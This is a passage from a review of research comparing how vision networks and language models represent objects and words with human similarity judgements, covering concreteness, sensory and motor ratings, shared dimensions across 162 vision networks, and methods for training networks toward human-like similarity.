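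Networks trained on unlabelled photographs share the broad categories with people, despite their low category matching rates in the table. When Takahashi and colleagues clustered each network's vectors, the clusters from SimCLR and SEER agreed with the human categories about as well as those from label-trained networks. The matching rate can be low even when the categories agree. In the example with animals and vehicles, a plan that matches every animal to a vehicle and every vehicle to an animal fits the distances about as well as the correct plan but would score 0. In the most favourable of the 500 plans, the SimCLR and SEER networks matched about 25 per cent of categories.

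### How much of the agreement is concreteness?

Categories may be one source of the agreement between networks and people about objects. For words in general, another possible source is concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* by removing concreteness from word vectors and measuring how much the agreement fell.

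Forty German speakers answered all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns, with one answer for each triplet. The similarity of two words was the share of their 38 shared triplets in which people kept them together. In RSA, the human similarities correlated at 0.53 with word2vec, 0.51 with FastText, 0.37 and 0.24 with two sizes of BERT, and 0.14 with GPT-2. For BERT and GPT-2, the researchers used the fixed vectors that enter the first layer, so these low figures are weak evidence about the models' later processing. The human similarities also correlated at 0.53 with differences in the concreteness ratings that participants gave afterwards, though participants had heard nothing about concreteness when they made their choices.

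To remove concreteness, the researchers used other words to fit a ridge regression that predicted each number in a word's vector from the word's concreteness. They then subtracted the predictions from the vectors of the 40 test words. Agreement with people fell by 20.6 per cent on average and by 26 per cent for word2vec, which would lower word2vec's correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, length or similarity of spelling lowered agreement by less than 7.6 per cent.

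Concreteness was the largest source of agreement that Iaia and colleagues identified, but about four fifths of the correlation remained without it. They go too far in their abstract when they conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness "but not on other dimensions", because the remaining agreement must have some other source and only three of the six other variables they tested concerned meaning.

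The choice of words also favoured concreteness. The researchers sorted a larger pool of nouns into 19 clusters by meaning, took the one in which concreteness varied most, and deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract words. Concreteness would probably have mattered less if the test had used the 20 THINGS categories. Removing imageability, or how easily a word brings an image to mind, had a smaller effect than removing concreteness, which is puzzling because the two ratings correlated at 0.93 across the 40 words. With so few words, the size of the drop may depend a lot on the details of the ratings.

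### Ratings of the senses and the body

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined 18 features one at a time to find where language models and people stop agreeing. (This is a different team from the one that gave definitions to LLaMA3-70B.) They used two sets of human ratings instead of the Binder ratings. Seven features came from the Glasgow Norms, in which 829 people rated words on properties such as pleasantness, arousal, size and concreteness. The other 11 came from the Lancaster Norms, in which 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a concept through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body.

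Four models from 2023 rated the same words, about 4,400 of them for the senses and actions. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how far "human beings" experience each concept. They then compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse than a person:

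| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The pattern barely changed when the researchers controlled for concreteness, so it doesn't arise just because sensory features matter more for concrete words.

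Xu, Peng and colleagues describe agreement between models and people as lowest for motor features. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) showed this clearly only for the two OpenAI models, where agreement was slightly lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, and much lower for motor features than for either. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, agreement was about equally poor for sensory and motor features. The researchers suggest that motor agreement may be low because people seldom describe their movements in text, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

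The study also examined the effect of training on images by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. The first model in each pair was trained on images as well as text, and the second only on text. If images were responsible for the first model's improvement over the second, the improvement should be largest for features related to vision. The study measured how closely each feature was related to vision by correlating people's ratings of it with their ratings of sight. These correlations ranged from 0.69 for imageability to 0.01 for taste, and they explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains across the 18 features and 26 per cent in Gemini's.

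This is suggestive, but the models in each pair also differ in many other ways, some of them undisclosed. For example, GPT-3.5 was further from human agreement on taste than on any other feature, and GPT-4 closed nearly the whole gap, although taste and sight are almost unrelated in the ratings. GPT-4 may have improved by using text better, since Turton and colleagues predicted the Binder attribute Taste from BERT's vectors better than any other attribute. A model can evidently learn a lot about taste from text and still rate it badly when asked.

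### What 162 vision networks have in common

The features that networks share with people may also be the ones they share with one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* describes a test of this on 162 networks and 22,248 photographs, 12 for each THINGS concept. The researchers computed each network's similarity matrix and split it into 50 non-negative dimensions. For every pair of networks, they matched the dimensions one to one. A dimension's universality score is its average match with its partners in the other 161 networks. The score is corrected for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than shuffled images would give, and 1 means every network has the dimension.

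The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on one network gave a typical ceiling of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across networks.

People looked at the 64 highest-scoring images for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme among the images for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped images by meaning, or by both meaning and appearance. The most universal dimensions mostly distinguished kinds of object, while the least universal ones mostly varied between photographs of the same kind.

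The shared dimensions also predicted people's choices better. The researchers split each network's dimensions at the median universality score and used each half to answer the human odd-one-out triplets:

| Dimensions used | Accuracy | Share of the distance from guessing to the noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The more universal half | 42% | about a quarter |
| The more model-specific half | 37% | about a tenth |

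Across networks, average universality correlated at 0.76 with accuracy on the human choices and at 0.74 with how well the dimensions predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, a region that responds to objects. Both correlations remained after the researchers accounted for how closely the dimensions followed object categories. Networks therefore share more with people than object categories, though the 5-percentage-point difference between the halves is modest.

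Removing a universal dimension damaged a network's similarity matrix about as much as removing a model-specific one. So a large part of what shapes a typical network's similarities is peculiar to that network and hard for people to interpret, which may help explain why networks' similarities match people's only moderately. This is also consistent with VGG-16's visual bias and the poorly matched dimensions that Du and colleagues found in chat models.

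### Why would networks and people converge?

There are at least three explanations for this overlap, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The world has a structure that any good learner finds | Networks that never see labels or text also match people, and so do other animals |
| People made the training data | The match depends on labels, captions and the choice of pictures, and is weak for things people seldom describe |
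| The tests favour agreement | The match changes with the objects, the question and the measure |

A strong version of the first explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they grow, even across images and text, because they approach the same underlying reality. Ramidi and Scharp accept that evidence for a shared geometry is growing but think it doesn't justify this conclusion. The geometry might instead come from the algorithms that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth under which people collected all the data.

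Some results do favour structure in the world as the explanation. SimCLR and SEER learned human-like categories without labels, and dimensions common to many networks predict brain activity in macaques, which have no language. Ramidi and Scharp also cite work on smell by Kumar and colleagues, who found that molecules with similar chemistry tend to get similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". The chemistry doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the descriptions must reflect some real structure.

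But better networks did not converge more in the study of 162 networks. Universality had almost no correlation with a network's size (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04).

The second explanation fits the details better. Matching individual objects depended on labels or captions. Language models match people least closely on movement and the senses, and the LLaMA3-70B study found its largest gaps in colour, which definitions rarely mention. The choice of training pictures can matter too. A network trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for the same kind of network trained on varied objects.

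Seven CLIP networks trained on different datasets from the web had unusually similar scores. The choice of data may hardly matter, or the seven datasets may be alike because they all consist of pictures people chose to put online. The direct comparisons of training methods are too small to show much. Among nine networks trained on the same images with or without captions, those trained only to match images with captions were the least universal, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

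The choice of test clearly affects which parts of the human space networks appear to share. Takahashi and colleagues argue that the THINGS task encourages people to judge by meaning, which favours networks trained on labels or captions, and the German nouns gave concreteness an unusually large role. But the tests can't be the whole explanation. Untrained networks scored near the minimum on the universality measure, and the ranking of the trained ones largely held (a correlation of 0.81) when the researchers switched to ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles.

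On present evidence, it is reasonable to attribute the shared broad categories to structure in the world and much of the finer agreement to human-made data. A stronger test would be to train networks on images that nobody selected, such as continuous video from a camera on an animal, and see whether the same dimensions appear.

### Training vision networks on human similarity

Researchers can also change a network to make it more human-like. The changes this requires, and the improvements that result, suggest what was wrong before. The largest such experiment, in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), has three steps.

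They began with a large pretrained vision network, the "teacher", and fitted a transformation x′ = Wx + b of its vectors to the THINGS choices. They used the probabilities that VICE assigns to all three possible answers, rather than only the answer a person gave, so that the teacher would also reflect how divided people are. A penalty kept W close to a uniform scaling, which preserves most of the network's original near-neighbour structure.

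Next, they used the teacher's vectors to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into 500 clusters. From these they drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher estimate how people would answer.

In the last step, they trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. To test the students, they collected new human choices called Levels, which separate three kinds of triplet:

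| Three images from | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 36 to 57% | 66 to 69% | 62% |
| The same category | 46 to 63% | 59 to 63% | 66% |
| Two categories (two images from one, one from the other) | 70 to 94% | up to 93% | 89% |

As in the study by Linhardt and colleagues, the answer most people gave counts as correct, so the scores can exceed the agreement among people.

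These results suggest that representing "broad categories" involves two separate abilities. Most of the original networks already grouped objects into categories well. They were poor at representing how the categories relate to one another, such as whether a dog is more like a fish or a chair, and the worst of them barely beat chance. Most random THINGS triplets test these relations between categories, which helps explain why networks that recognise objects well often score badly on them.

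In one of the original networks, for instance, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, they were close to other animals. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On triplets from very different categories, its correlation with people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before training and between 0.48 and 0.51 after.

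The training also helped networks learn new image classes from one example each, in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The other eight combinations didn't improve, so human-like similarity doesn't help with every task. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also warn that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions that a technical system should perhaps not copy.

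The teacher gives the clearest evidence about the original mismatch. It reached 61.7 per cent on the THINGS triplets, about 85 per cent of the distance from guessing to the ceiling of 66.7. Since the transformation can't add information about an image, most of the information people use must have been in the vectors already, but with the wrong weights, as in the earlier tests of CLIP. The students' results are harder to interpret, because training changed the networks themselves and could have added information that only the teacher had.

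In the study of 162 networks, training towards human similarity also raised universality in eight of the nine networks tested. This is consistent with networks sharing the human-like part of their spaces and differing mainly in the rest, though all nine had learned from the same kind of human data.

### Teaching the 66 dimensions in words

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* describes a similar attempt with models that handle both images and text. As the earlier results for Qwen3-VL showed, training on written explanations based on the SPoSE dimensions brought the models' choices closer to people's. The researchers also measured the effects on two general tests, MMMU (university-level questions with pictures) and MMBench (everyday picture understanding). These are the scores of the three Qwen3-VL models before and after training, in per cent:

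| Test | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 48.4 → 51.6 | 50.7 → 54.2 | 53.2 → 57.6 |
| MMBench, overall | 83.0 → 81.4 | 83.9 → 83.9 | 87.4 → 83.9 |
| MMBench, physical properties | 67.0 → 75.0 | 61.0 → 77.0 | 73.0 → 76.0 |
| MMBench, spatial relationships | 66.7 → 49.4 | 56.8 → 53.1 | 74.1 → 64.2 |

The overall loss on MMBench was small, but the loss in spatial relationships was large, possibly because the odd-one-out examples include an instruction to focus on each object and ignore the background, and few of the 66 dimensions concern where things are. It is less clear that human similarity caused the gains. About 229,000 of the 309,000 training examples were ordinary image tasks, added to preserve the models' other skills, and these may have raised some of the scores.

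The controls are more informative for the human triplets. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 56.6 per cent before training, 56.2 after training on the choices alone, and 59.3 after training with the explanations. For the 4B model, training with explanations that weren't based on a human dimension lowered the score from 53.4 to 47.6 per cent, and training with a one-word label for the dimension lowered it to 42.8. So neither seeing people's answers nor practising explanations was enough to raise the score. E and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models had internalised human criteria.

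However, the explanations are often poor. Another model rated 93 per cent of them as relying on the intended dimension, but only 70 per cent as logically valid and 55 per cent as free of forced connections. In one example, the dimension is "food-related" and people had left out a corset, keeping bacon and a piggy bank together. The explanation connects the piggy bank to food because savings can buy bacon, but people may well have paired the two because both relate to pigs.

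The experiment is also weaker evidence than the teacher network about what the models lacked. Each of the 1,854 objects appears about 130 times in the 80,000 training triplets, and the test used new triplets of the same objects, so the models could have learned facts about particular objects as well as a general way of comparing them. The 4B model's accuracy had fallen when the prompt told it the right dimension, but some of its errors were failures to answer, because with prompts of this kind it often got stuck listing irrelevant properties until it ran out of space. The drop therefore may not mean that the model couldn't use the dimension.

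The researchers report that the models' similarities also moved closer to human brain activity. They set all negative changes to almost zero before drawing their brain maps, on the grounds that these changes were tiny, so the maps can show only improvements.

### Letting the similarities change with context

Vision networks trained on human similarity still give each pair of images one similarity, whatever else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* describes a model in which a further image, c, changes the similarity of images i and j:

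s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A꜀ xⱼ

The matrix A꜀, computed from the context image, reweights the directions of the space. In an invented example with two dimensions, animal and vehicle, a horse and cart scores (1, 1), a dog (1, 0) and a canoe (0, 1). Without this reweighting, the horse and cart has a similarity of 1 to both the dog and the canoe. If the context is a deer and A꜀ doubles the weight of animal and halves that of vehicle, the similarities become 2 and 0.5, and the canoe is the odd one out. In a real triplet of a horse and cart, a dog and a canoe, with a deer as context, people also chose the canoe as the odd one out, while the model without context chose the dog.

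The researchers tested this on three vision networks and on versions of them trained to match human similarity judgements, using the method of Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues. For each network, they compared the original similarities, a fixed transformation fitted to the new task, and the same transformation with context added. Accuracy rose at each step for all six networks, and adding context improved it by up to 15 per cent over the fixed transformation. Context also helped the networks already trained on human similarity, so better fixed similarities don't make it unnecessary.

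Part of the gain comes from how the task was built. In the human data, collected by Roads and Love, people saw one central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it, rather than choosing an odd one out. The researchers turned each answer into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones, with the central image as context. The "odd" image is therefore the one people found less similar to the context, so a model that isn't given the context lacks the main basis for the answer.

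Nothing comparable exists for THINGS, where people see only the three objects, so the gain there could be much smaller. The model's flexibility also makes it harder to interpret. It can reweight any direction in the space, while people seem to shift their attention between a limited set of properties, so a model that predicts their choices better by reweighting doesn't necessarily have dimensions more like theirs.
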